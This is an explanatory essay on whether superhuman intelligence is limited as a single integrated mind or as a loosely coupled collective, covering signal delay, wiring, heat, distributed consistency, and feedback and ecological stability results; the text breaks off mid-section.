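# Integrated minds and loosely coupled collectives: what limits superhuman intelligence

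## What an integrated mind and a loosely coupled collective are

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across most kinds of thinking, which excludes a program that only excels at chess. Such an intellect could be one mind whose parts work together as closely as the regions of a brain. It could also be an enormous number of separate minds, perhaps none of them cleverer than a capable person, that divide up work and send each other messages as people in a company do. If intelligence can go far beyond the human level, the limit could be set by either the best possible single mind or the best possible group.

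The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but faster by several orders of magnitude. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter, roughly as a human is smarter than a chimpanzee. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects, and the system's performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (Bostrom's definition, as given in the EA Forum entry *Collective superintelligence*).

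The speed and collective forms of superintelligence differ even when they put in the same hours of thought, as a thousand people and one person sped up a thousandfold would. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes three disadvantages of the collective. It needs a task that splits into parallel pieces, it generally has more communication overhead, and none of its members is as fast as the fast mind. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. This suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable collective can. The post considers one exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but mostly sets it aside because one fast system could take up different approaches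 in turn. That assumes the fast mind can drop its habits of thought when it switches, which is far from obvious.

Bostrom declined to rank the forms. Speed suits long chains of steps that must be done in order, while a collective suits work that can be divided into parts. He thought a quality superintelligence might solve problems that no collective of ordinary minds could, but this is disputed. He also remarked that collectives vary in how tightly integrated they are, and that one whose members grow steadily more integrated may at some point become a single unified intellect, which would make minds and collectives two ends of a range.

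### Coupling

Systems along that range differ in coupling, which is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part affects the others. The parts of an integrated mind share one current state and act on it together. Each member of a loosely coupled collective keeps its own state and exchanges only limited messages with the rest.

The two halves of a human brain are tightly coupled. A band of nerve fibres, the corpus callosum, joins them. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) puts the number of fibres at 200 to 250 million. Almost everything one half registers soon reaches the other.

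Copies of one AI model are harder to classify as one mind or a collective. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, lists ways in which digital minds can share what people cannot. An operator can copy a system's memory along with its code, so that a new instance starts with all of the old one's experience. Instances of the same model can also pool raw learning signals, for example by averaging the small corrections that training makes to each one's internal numbers. But even identical copies are not coupled while they work on separate problems, because neither has access to the other's progress until something transmits it. If both read and write one memory at every step, they come close to being one mind. If a training run merges their lessons overnight, they share what they learned before the merge but not what each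 learns during the day.

A firm is looser. Its employees have detailed conversations, but each leaves with a private, partial version of what they agreed. Science is looser still, because results spread mostly through papers, which take months to appear and which other scientists are free to ignore. In a market, coupling is fast but weak. A price change can reach every trader almost at once, but it carries almost no information about why the price moved. Because speed and strength can differ in this way, systems can't strictly be placed on a single scale from tight to loose, although the two extremes are clear.

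Tighter coupling is not necessarily better. Genewein and colleagues relay an argument from N. Lawrence that the narrowness of human speech is partly an advantage. People can say much less than they can think, so they have to form compact models of the world and of one another to communicate, and a machine that can transmit far more might never need to. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some grasp of human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough. They also leave open what societies of superintelligences would look like. Such a society might be a vast body of near-identical instances that share knowledge continuously, which they compare to the Borg of *Star Trek*, or a market-like crowd of very different specialists.

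### Joined brains

Two brains wired directly together would fall between a single brain and a committee, but nobody has built such a system. The computer scientists Sotala and Valpola call the result a coalesced mind. The connection could be light, letting two people occasionally exchange information, or the two minds could merge fully into one stream of conscious thought.

They reason from the opposite operation, cutting the corpus callosum, which produces a split brain. They follow the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's reading that each hemisphere of a split brain has its own knowledge, preferences, attention and control of movement. Joining two brains should then resemble the same operation in reverse, and by analogy would take a comparable number of connections, at least millions. The implant they cite for controlling a robotic hand had 96 electrodes, about ten thousand times too few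 even for the low end of that estimate.

The mechanism they propose shows what it means for the parts of a brain to share one current state. Each region of the cortex responds mainly to its own primary input, such as signals from the eyes. Often that input fits several interpretations, and the region settles on the one that signals from other regions support most. Because the regions all influence one another in this way, at any moment most of them tend to settle on the same object or event. The person experiences this as having one focus of attention. Neuroscientists call the process biased competition, and simulations of it have reproduced many features of human attention. They argue that with enough fibres between two brains, the competition would run across both, and the two brains would settle on the same thing together.

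That would leave the merged mind with a single focus of attention, which is little gain from combining two brains. Within one cortex, the activity patterns of two simultaneous trains of thought would interfere with each other. Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to join people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that could keep several trains of thought separate while pooling the memory changes each one produces. The merged mind would then have one memory and several focuses of attention, much like AI copies that pool what they learn. Integrating a brain with such a device would take at least days, and more likely months or years, because brain tissue has to learn what the incoming signals predict.

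The coupling within a brain can also vary over a day. Several mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and the sleeping half has no memory of what happened while it slept until both halves have been awake together.

The paper's most useful example here involves an economist and a physicist. A phenomenon in economics may have a counterpart in physics that only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. The two could explain their fields to each other, but they would first have to know that the explanation was worth the time. This limits communication in general, because someone has to suspect that a message matters before sending it. A merged mind would have both pieces of knowledge and could notice the connection by chance. But minds that merge also take on each other's mistakes and conflicting aims, and the paper describes a scenario in which an enemy builds a deliberately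 flawed mind to join a rival coalescence and damage it.

All of this is speculation, as the paper more or less acknowledges when it says it omits many details of implementation. The main evidence comes from separating brain halves that grew up together. No experiment has tested whether two brains that grew up apart would fuse or merely distract each other.

### MegaEarth

Bostrom illustrated a loosely coupled collective with a thought experiment about MegaEarth, a planet with the same communication and coordination technology as the real Earth but a million times as many people. With about seven billion people on the real Earth, MegaEarth would have seven thousand trillion. If at least one person in every ten billion is a scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have at least 700,000 of them alive at once, along with proportionally more people of slightly lesser talent.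 Bostrom concluded that new ideas would appear very quickly and that MegaEarth's civilisation would be a loosely integrated collective superintelligence.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz objected that adding more people had already been tried on a small scale and had failed. Athens in the fourth century BC had Aristotle among perhaps a few hundred intellectuals, and Europe in 1700 had Newton among fewer than 200 million people. The world now has perhaps a thousand or ten thousand times as many trained composers as in Mozart's day, but not a thousand Mozarts. Using four lists of significant advances, Goetz also found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000. Over the same period the number of journals rose by about the same factor, and he guessed that the number of scientists did too. If so, the yearly total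 of important advances stayed roughly flat even as the number of scientists grew.

His explanation was that researchers have limited attention. If each of *N* researchers reads *c* papers a year, the field does *cN* readings a year, and most of them go to authors who are already well known. The number of researchers with a wide readership therefore grows much more slowly than *N*. If MegaEarth's scientists read no faster than Earth's and write just as much, each sees a share of the literature a million times smaller.

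The objection is weaker than it first looks. Goetz had not published the count, though he offered to email a draft. Lists of significant advances also tend to include only a limited number per generation. One reply argued similarly that people judge significance against its context and pick out the top layer, while a modern discovery rests on many more layers of work than an old one did. Another participant noted that Athens and Newton's Europe come to mind because they had Aristotle and Newton. When pressed, Goetz conceded that there might well be ten thousand living composers better than Mozart. He meant that nobody can recognise that many, which is a claim about the audience more than about the supply of talent.

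The most popular rival explanation was that earlier scientists took the easy discoveries. A physicist in the discussion described this from experience with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiment, which led to a Nobel Prize, involved putting a flake on a surface, attaching a few wires and measuring at low temperature. Some years later, to get a publishable result, researchers had to build a flawless stack of several materials with wires at exact positions, then destroy the surface underneath. Goetz's view also seems to imply that shrinking science back to its size in 1700 would leave progress unchanged, which the physicist doubted.

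So the objection is right that a collective's output isn't proportional to its headcount, and that the MegaEarth argument needs a further premise about how its geniuses find, check and use one another's work. The cause of the shortfall is still unknown because, as one participant complained, every proposed explanation fits the same facts. The cause matters a great deal to the comparison between minds and groups. If the bottleneck is attention, a better-organised collective could escape it, and so might one mind that holds the whole literature at once. If the easy discoveries have already been made, a single great mind faces the same harder problems as everyone else. Some delays would hold up both equally, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for years.

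### Superhuman compared with whom?

Even if MegaEarth worked as Bostrom imagined, calling it superhuman would be ambiguous, because ordinary groups routinely outperform individuals. An article on AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to AI risk, points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. By that standard, superhuman intelligence has existed for centuries. The article adds that no number of people will write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at a second per move, so whether a group counts as superhuman depends on the task as well as on what it is compared with.

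Bostrom dealt with this by defining collective superintelligence relative to the present. A group must vastly outperform anything that exists in the early twenty-first century, including today's best groups. The threshold therefore depends on the date, and he accepted that humanity today comes close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the world's population was at least a thousand times smaller. A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion found this strange, arguing that if something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, something similar should happen when an organisation reaches it, and that using different thresholds for different kinds of entity makes them hard to compare.

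Genewein and colleagues instead compare the system with a fixed group of humans. An artificial superintelligence must, at a minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should take a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, the system would have to outperform 300,000 years of expert work within one year. The experts may use only the technology and culture available in 2010, because with unlimited tools they could build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance, but they kept the first.

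This threshold applies equally to a mind and a collective because it sets no condition on internal structure. The report states explicitly that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances running in parallel. The threshold's weakness is the phrase "well-coordinated", which refers to the best that such a group could hypothetically achieve. No group of 30,000 experts has ever worked like that. Members of real groups lose time in meetings, duplicate work and misunderstand each other. A system could therefore outperform every actual research field and corporation of that size and still fall short of the threshold. Nobody knows how far short, because nobody knows how much perfect coordination would improve a group's performance.

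Once the rival is fixed, the original question becomes four questions. The first is how large an integrated mind can grow before signals take too long to cross it. The second is whether that mind is stable, because one small enough for fast signals might still be so tightly coupled that a disturbance in one part spreads to the rest and grows. The third is whether a problem divides into pieces that the members of a collective can solve and check separately. This depends partly on the problem itself, so it would still matter if messages were instant and used no resources. The fourth is how much time and error the collective adds by dividing the work and combining the results, which can make it fail even when the problem divides well.

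## How large one mind can grow before signal delay divides it

The parts of a mind can share one current state only if signals about a change reach them before much else has changed. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Until a signal arrives, a distant part keeps working from old information, and its results also take time to get back. Adding components or speeding them up can make a mind more capable, but either makes this problem worse, because more components take up more space and faster ones do more work before a signal arrives. Separately, delay can make a system oscillate.

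### The delay ratio

Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, surveyed the physical limits on very large computers. He measured delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time one part needs for one step of processing:

delay ratio = length / (signal speed × time per step)

The ratio of signal delay to step time is the number of steps a part completes while a signal travels from the far side. At a ratio of a thousand, the information it receives from there is a thousand steps out of date.

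Sandberg assumed that the human brain is 0.1 metres long, carries signals at 100 metres a second and takes one millisecond per step, so the ratio of signal delay to step time is about 1. His later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, puts delays in the brain at a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds and the maximum firing rate of neurons at 100 times a second, which gives a ratio between 0.1 and 10. On either estimate, no part of a human brain has to wait many steps for a signal from another.

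For a sphere of radius *R*, with signals moving at the speed of light *c*, the essay gives a longest delay of 2*R*/*c*. The average delay between two random points is 36*R*/(35*c*), so a signal travels slightly farther than the radius on average.

We can use this average to find the largest mind for a given speed. The numbers here are not Sandberg's, but they are calculated from his formula. Suppose a mind can tolerate a delay ratio of 10, the top of the human range, and its parts take one step per nanosecond. The average delay can then be at most ten nanoseconds. Setting 36*R*/35*c* equal to that gives a radius of about 2.9 metres, so the mind has to fit into a large room. A mind the size of the Earth has an average delay of about 22 milliseconds. To keep the same ratio, its parts must take 2.2 milliseconds over each step, or about 460 steps a second. This is faster than neurons fire but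 about two million times slower than the room-sized mind.

Sandberg's own version is stricter because it requires the longest delay to be no more than about one step. This limits a mind with nanosecond steps to centimetres in size, and a planet-sized mind to 25 steps a second. If a part has to send a request and wait for the answer, the permitted radius halves again.

If both spheres hold equally many parts per cubic metre, the Earth-sized one has about 10¹⁹ times as many, so even at its slower pace it takes trillions of times as many steps a second in total. But it loses the ability to get through a long chain of steps quickly, which was the main advantage of Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Delay matters less for a mind that only needs to keep up with people. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and Sandberg calculated that a software mind running at that pace could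 extend about 30,000 kilometres before delay slowed it down.

Shrinking a mind doesn't lower its delay ratio if its parts are also made fast enough. One imaginary computer in Sandberg's 1999 paper is a cloud of machines around a star, as wide as the Earth's orbit, with a delay ratio of nearly 10¹⁵. Another is a 100-kilometre ball of matter denser than an atomic nucleus. Its ratio is far higher, about 3 × 10²⁰, because it computes with nuclear reactions, which are very fast.

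### Wiring and heat

In a real machine, the links that carry signals take up room, which the discussion of the sphere has so far ignored. Sandberg's third computer, Zeus, shows how much. It is a "Jupiter brain", or planet-sized computer, made from a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius. (A solid diamond ball much larger than that would crush its own centre.) The processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres across, just small enough for light to cross one in a single step of one picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Each node has about 100 links, nearly all to neighbours. Only one in a hundred goes to a distant node, which is enough for a message to travel between any two nodes in a small number of hops.

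Even with so few long links, they take up nearly all the space. If nodes fill a sphere at a constant density, their number grows with the cube of the radius. The length of a long link grows with the radius too, so the total volume of links grows with its fourth power. In Zeus the links need about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes. Sandberg therefore put all the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, like the cortex of a brain, and filled the interior with links. (His count of the nodes, 5 × 10³⁷, must be a slip, since that many would not fit into the planet. The ratio is unaffected because the number of nodes cancels out.)

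On the same assumptions, wiring would fill half of a ball only about four kilometres in radius. Thinner links would raise that radius. Fewer long links would too, but they would reduce contact between distant parts, and that contact was the reason for having one mind.

Heat also limits size, because a larger ball has less surface through which to cool each cubic metre. If the ball cools only by radiating heat, its largest possible radius is 3σ*T*⁴/*P*, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, *T* the highest temperature the material can stand and *P* the heat produced per cubic metre. Sandberg's later essay sets *T* at 3,600 kelvin, about where ordinary matter melts. At that temperature, a ball that produces as much heat per cubic centimetre as a computer processor, about 100 watts, could be only 29 centimetres in radius. One with the power density of a human brain could reach two kilometres,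 though brain tissue itself could not survive the heat.

Coolant pipes allow larger machines, but they take up space and push the computing parts further apart. In Sandberg's example of a one-kilometre system built from efficient circuits, the pipes leave well under one per cent of the volume for computing parts when the circuits run at full speed. At three per cent of full speed, the circuits produce a thousandth of the heat, and computing parts can fill 86 per cent of the volume.

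Slower parts lower the delay ratio as well as the heat, but less heat also permits a larger machine. The same thousandfold reduction raises the largest radius of a ball without pipes from 470 metres to 470 kilometres, while the distance over which parts can stay synchronised grows only about 32 times. If the builder uses all the available room, the number of separately synchronised regions rises about 30,000-fold, and the system as a whole "becomes less unified", as Sandberg puts it. The builder could avoid this by keeping the machine smaller, but the heat limit means that the machine with the most total computing power is badly integrated.

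Zeus runs at 4 kelvin and can shed only about ten billion watts of heat, roughly what ten large power stations produce. It depends on reversible computing, which erases no information and so need not, in principle, give off heat. However, correcting errors and dealing with an unpredictable outside world both erase information.

### Distance inside brains

Animal brains, whose signals travel far slower than light, provide evidence on the wiring problem. Grey matter contains the bodies of nerve cells, and white matter contains the long fibres that join distant areas. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, reported that white matter grows proportionally faster than grey because larger brains need longer fibres. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, confirmed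 this with brain scans of 201 animals. In their data, white matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.16, so ten times as much grey matter comes with about fourteen times as much white. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured 45 species and found a higher exponent of 1.28 for the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, and 1.13 for the cerebellum.

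Researchers dispute whether one law covers all mammals. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* reports that white matter does not scale with grey matter in the same way across mammalian groups. Adding neurons also enlarges some brains much more than others. According to figures in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, ten times as many neurons would make a rodent's cortex about 45 times larger but a primate's only about nine times larger. Puxeddu and colleagues cite an estimate that even in primates, white matter grows faster than grey matter, roughly as grey matter to the power 4/3.

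Delay also grows with size. An elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's, which would make it about 170 times as wide if the two had the same shape. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling the width of a bare fibre doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 per cent to its speed. In fibres insulated with myelin, speed rises in proportion to width. Thickening every fibre in a large mammal's brain would make it catastrophically big, according to *The brain timewise*.

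Large brains have a few fast routes instead. In humans, a signal takes between 3 and 300 milliseconds to cross from one hemisphere to the other, depending on the fibre, but the fastest crossing takes less than 5 milliseconds in every mammal studied. *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) found much the same from shrews to whales. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, most fibres are equally thin in small and large brains, but large brains also have a small population of thick fibres. These thick fibres are probably why *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* reported similar crossing times in rats, monkeys and humans. It measured an early response, which depends on the faster fibres and reveals little about the slow majority.

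Most other signals travel only short distances. Puxeddu and colleagues found that in larger brains, distance hampers communication more and modules, which are groups of densely connected areas, are more compact. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that dividing a brain into specialised areas makes up for poor connections and is not a sign of greater intelligence. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* raises the possibility that the slow passage of signals between the two hemispheres favoured giving them different jobs. If so, larger brains are already slightly closer to being collectives.

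None of this identifies a size at which a brain stops being one mind, and a whale still behaves as one animal. The geometric constraint carries over to machines because long links take up space at any signal speed. A designer therefore has to choose between connecting distant parts well and having them do more on their own.

### One state on many machines

Computer engineers have the same problem whenever they keep one record on machines in different places. In 2002 Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved a limit on how well anyone can solve it. Their definition of consistency is close to one shared current state. Every operation must appear to happen at a single instant on a single machine, so anyone who reads a value after someone has changed it gets the new value or a later one. A system is available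 if every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.

The proof supposes that the machines are split into two groups and that all messages between the groups are lost. A user changes a value in the first group, which must confirm the change to remain available. A second user then reads the value from the second group, which must also answer. Because the second group hasn't received the change, it returns the old value, which violates consistency. When the link is broken, the system must therefore either give an answer that may be out of date or not answer.

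The theorem is about lost messages, but engineers often stretch it into a general rule that any system must give up one of three properties. *The CAP theorem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, calls this the usual misinterpretation. The reasoning does apply to delay in one respect. Until a message arrives, the machines at the far end are in the same position as if it had been lost. They can answer at once and risk being wrong, or they can wait.

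In the simplest consistent scheme that Gilbert and Lynch describe, one central machine holds the shared value, and every other machine forwards each request to it and waits for the reply. In an Earth-sized system with that machine at the centre, a request from the surface and its reply would take at least 42 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. A chain of steps that each depended on the latest shared value would therefore run no faster than about 24 steps a second, however fast the local processors were.

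Gilbert and Lynch also describe a compromise for machines with clocks. When messages go missing, a machine may return old values, but once the links have worked for a fixed period, all the machines must be up to date. That seems a more realistic standard for a mind than perfect consistency. A brain has no central part that holds the true state, and its areas always work from slightly old reports of one another. This does no harm as long as the reports arrive while they are still useful. A split brain appears to give up consistency in order to keep answering, since each half goes on responding and the two can disagree.

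### Fast parts and a slow whole

But a mind does not need to run at one speed. People react quickly even though their brains are slow as a whole. Sandberg's 1999 paper explains this by a hierarchy in which low-level systems do most of the processing on their own and slower, higher levels regulate them when needed. He conjectured that a hierarchy with more levels could support a much larger mind that stayed unified at the top. The highest level would be slow but would feel as if it acted in real time, much as people take credit for movements that lower levels of their brains began several hundred milliseconds before they were aware of them.

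The later essay adds that such a hierarchy could be very large and arbitrarily slow. The outside world might seem to move at a convenient speed to the hierarchy as a whole, but seem frozen to its members.

A hierarchy avoids the size limits in the earlier examples because only the top level has to wait for signals from everywhere, but its parts must work independently for long periods. In Zeus, a node completes about 40 billion steps in the time a signal takes to cross the planet. If each step felt as long as the millisecond Sandberg assumed for a neuron, the wait would feel like fifteen months, and the nodes would be in less close contact than scientists who learn of each other's work through journals.

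### Light instead of nerve fibres

Another reply is that the limits seen in brains come from slow nerve fibres. Shainline (2018) argued in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* for hardware that computes with electronic circuits and communicates with light. His argument rests on a neuroscience theory that brain areas combine information by briefly firing in rhythm. For one neuron to draw another into the rhythm, its signal must arrive within one cycle. Two neurons can therefore be at most *v*/*f* apart, where *v* is the signal speed and *f* the number of cycles per second.

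Shainline checked the formula on the human cortex. With signals at 2 metres a second and a rhythm of 6 cycles a second, it predicts that 19 billion neurons can take part, close to the 16 billion the cortex contains. The closeness of the match depends on choosing 6 cycles, because the rhythm ranges from 4 to 8 cycles a second and the prediction falls from about 43 billion to 11 billion across that range. The result still supports the idea that the human cortex is about as large as its slowest common rhythm allows. The delay ratio also depends heavily on which fibres one counts. Using Shainline's signal speed of 2 metres a second in Sandberg's 1999 formula would give the brain a ratio of 50 instead of 1.

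The same rule allows much larger systems if signals travel at the speed of light. A network could combine information across a large data centre a million times a second, or across the surface of the Earth about four times a second, which matches the slow end of the human cortex's range. Shainline's artificial synapses (the junctions between neurons) are about a thousand times wider than biological ones, but he calculated that ten billion times as many could take part in one rhythm. He acknowledged that wiring and cooling might reduce this to a hundred thousand times as many.

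Nobody has built such a system, and power would be a serious problem. Shainline's circuits produce only about 10 watts of heat per square metre, but they work near absolute zero, where removing one watt of heat takes about a thousand watts of power. A large data centre would need about a gigawatt, which is feasible. Covering the Earth's surface with these circuits would take roughly thirty times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Shainline suggested cold asteroids as a better site.

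Optical links do not change Sandberg's limits either, since Zeus already uses light. They only raise signal speed from that of nerves to the physical maximum. Shainline's Earth-sized network is another hierarchy, in which each data-centre-sized region settles its state every microsecond and the whole network settles a few times a second.

### Whether the result is one mind

Shainline thought an asteroid belt with optical links would be a community rather than a single mind, because delays of several seconds or more would be like the gaps in a conversation between people. But he assumed that the asteroids kept up at least a thousand cycles a second, whereas he had let the Earth-sized network slow down to four. His formula sets no minimum frequency, so a belt whose common rhythm took an hour or so per cycle would pass the same test.

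So the speed of light limits how large a mind can be at a given speed, but it sets no absolute maximum size. An Earth-sized system that took only 460 steps a second would be one mind as much as a person is. Whether a system is one mind becomes doubtful when its parts run much faster than the whole. The parts of a human brain do this to a small degree. Sandberg's and Shainline's figures imply that a neuron can fire at most about 25 times during one cycle of the slow rhythm that spans the cortex. In the Earth-sized optical network, a region would go through 250,000 of its own cycles for each cycle of the whole.

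What a part can do during the signal delay probably matters more than how many steps it takes. A patch of human cortex cannot form a plan in 25 firings. But the 2.9-metre sphere from the earlier example could be a complete and very fast mind, and the Earth has room for about 10¹⁹ of them. Each would take about 22 million steps while an average message crossed the planet. In that time it could change its beliefs, drop one plan and start another before news of this reached the rest of the system. Each sphere would therefore be a member of a loosely coupled collective, even if they all followed a common plan that changed slowly. Sandberg calls the whole a "civilization" in the passage about members who find the universe frozen.

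A builder could prevent this by letting the spheres act only on what they had all agreed on. They would then stay one mind, but would spend nearly all their time waiting for agreement.

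## When tight coupling makes a system unstable

A mind whose signals all arrive in time can still fail if its parts react to one another too strongly. Similarly, a microphone near its own loudspeaker picks up the loudspeaker's sound, and the loudspeaker plays it again. Raising the volume changes only how strongly the two are coupled. At low volume each repetition is fainter than the last, but above a certain volume each is louder, and a faint hum becomes a howl.

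A system is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. In a mind, the disturbance might be a misread signal or a burst of activity in one region. If it grew, the whole mind could swing between two responses or get stuck on a mistake. Researchers have worked out when several kinds of system become unstable, each under its own assumptions.

### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose one part of a system has to keep some quantity at a target, and *x* is the current error. The part reduces the error at a rate *k*, but its reading of the error is *T* seconds old:

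d*x*/d*t* = −*k x*(*t* − *T*)

Without a delay, the error shrinks smoothly, and a higher *k* makes it shrink faster. If information about the error arrives *T* seconds late, the part keeps correcting for *T* seconds after the error has gone, so it overshoots. It then takes another *T* seconds to detect the overshoot. People do the same with a shower whose hot water comes through a long pipe when they turn the tap too far, wait, and then turn it too far back.

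A standard result in control theory is that the error settles only if *kT* is below π/2, or about 1.57. On the border between settling and growing, the error swings forever at a constant size, so we can write it as *x* = cos(ω*t*), where ω is how fast it swings. Its rate of change is −ω sin(ω*t*). Under the equation, this must equal −*k* cos(ω*t* − ω*T*), which happens when ω*T* = π/2 and ω = *k*, so *kT* = π/2. Each correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so over a full cycle the corrections enlarge the error as much as they reduce it.

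An Earth-sized mind with an average signal delay of 22 milliseconds can become unstable in two ways. If it corrects errors at a rate of 50 per second, *kT* is 1.1, and the error overshoots, but each swing is about a third as large as the one before. Doubling the rate to 100 per second raises *kT* to 2.2, and each swing is then about 2.4 times as large as the last. After ten swings, which take less than a second, the disturbance has grown about 7,000-fold. Doubling the mind's radius instead also raises *kT* to 2.2, because it doubles the delay. The highest safe rate is about 70 per second for the Earth-sized mind and about 157 million per second for a room-sized mind with a delay of ten nanoseconds.

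The delay ratio limits how much of an error a part can safely correct in each step. At a ratio of 10, the limit is about 15 per cent. Room-sized minds spread around the Earth have a ratio of about 22 million, so if they regulated a planet-wide quantity together, they could safely correct at most about one 14-millionth of an error per step.

All of this assumes a single quantity, a single delay and a correction strictly proportional to the old error. A part may also have damping that acts at once, shrinking the error at a rate *a* even without the delayed correction. If *a* is at least *k*, the error settles however long the delay is. A part can also keep track of corrections it has already sent and allow for their effect before sending more. Engineers use such predictions to control slow industrial processes, and the predictions work only as well as the model behind them. The limit of π/2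 is therefore strict only for a system that treats old information as current.

The equation also lets the swings grow without limit. In a real system, some component eventually reaches its maximum output, and the swings stop growing but continue.

### Many interacting parts

Even without delays, a system can become unstable if it has enough links. In 1972 Robert May analyzed large random systems mathematically and found that they tend to be unstable. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* describes a consensus among ecologists in the 1950s that complexity makes ecosystems more stable. Robert MacArthur had supported this view by arguing that more species and interactions give energy more paths through a food web.

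May imagined *S* species at an equilibrium. Each would return to it by itself after a disturbance, at a rate he set to 1. He then linked a share *C* of all possible pairs and chose the effect of each species on the other at random, with positive and negative effects equally likely and a typical size *s*. For large *S*, the system is almost certainly stable if

*s*√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1.

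Any small disturbance of such a system is a mixture of patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate (an eigenvalue of the matrix of effects). Without links, every pattern shrinks at rate 1. Random links make the rates differ, and the spread increases with *s*√(*SC*). When *s*√(*SC*) reaches 1, the slowest-shrinking pattern stops shrinking, and above 1 it grows. The square root appears because the effects on each part go in both directions and partly cancel.

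With 100 parts and a tenth of all possible links, each part is linked to about ten others, so *SC* is 10 and *s* must stay below 0.32. With 1,000 parts and the same share of links, each part is linked to about 100 others and the limit falls to 0.10. If the larger system keeps only ten links per part, its limit stays at 0.32. The limit in May's model therefore depends on the number of links per part, and size alone does not lower it. If a million parts all affected one another directly, *s* would have to stay below 0.001.

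The strength is relative to each part's own damping. If every part returned to equilibrium twice as fast, all these limits would double.

### Which way the links push

In May's matrices, the effect of one species on another is unrelated to the effect in the other direction. In real ecosystems, the two effects are usually related. A predator gains from its prey while the prey loses, and two species that help each other both gain. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how the stability threshold changes when effects are paired in these ways.

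If each pair has opposite signs, as with predators and prey, *s*√(*SC*) can rise to π/(π − 2), or about 2.75, before the system becomes unstable, assuming the strengths follow a normal distribution. If each pair has the same sign, with helpful and harmful pairs equally common, the limit drops to π/(π + 2), or about 0.61. For *C* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5, a random system becomes unstable at 41 species, a predator–prey system at 303, and the same-sign mixture at 15. All three systems can contain exactly the same numbers, arranged differently.

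The effect is even larger if every part reinforces every part that it has a link to. The pushes no longer cancel, so the limit falls with the number of partners instead of its square root. Using Allesina and Tang's criteria with a damping of 1 and *C* = 0.1 gives these limits on *s*:

| Effects within each linked pair | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated | 0.32 | 0.10 |
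| Same sign, half of pairs helpful and half harmful | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| All reinforcing | 0.13 | 0.013 |

Two parts that influence each other with opposite signs work like a thermostat. If the first rises, it raises the second, which then pushes the first back down. Excitatory and inhibitory nerve cells can form such pairs, though the cortex does not consist only of these pairs.

Allesina and Tang also found a case in which tighter coupling adds stability. For a given *s*, a predator–prey system is more stable when it has fewer weak links and its links are more similar in strength. If all its links had exactly the same strength, the system could be any size and still be stable. This contradicts the common belief that weak links stabilise food webs.

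Structure can also reduce this advantage. In their simulations with *C* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5, predator–prey systems with no further structure were stable at least half of the time up to 314 species. When they arranged the same kind of links into a realistic food web with the niche model, the limit fell to 149 species. The limit for random systems was 50.

*Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of such results, gives a more general formula. If *d* is the damping and ρ the correlation between the two directions of each link, the system is stable when *s*√(*SC*)(1 + ρ) < *d*. Compared with no correlation, a correlation of −0.5 doubles the permitted strength, and one close to +1 nearly halves it. Finding the threshold of a particular system therefore requires measuring its links in both directions.

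### Does dividing a system into modules help?

May suggested that systems would be more stable if their links were mostly inside separate blocks. In his example, 12 species with 15 per cent of the possible links between them had almost no chance of being stable. When the same number of species was split into three separate blocks of four, with 45 per cent of the possible links inside each block, the chance was 35 per cent. He warned that such examples had only qualitative significance.

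Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, tested the idea on systems with two groups of species. They kept the overall number and strength of the links fixed, varied how many links fell within groups rather than between them, and compared how much damping each version needed to be stable. Modules made the system moderately more stable when the two grohad about the same size and the average effect of one species on another was negative. With equal groups and an average effect of zero or more, modules made no difference. With unequal groups, they often made the system less stable, and clearly did when the average effect was positive.

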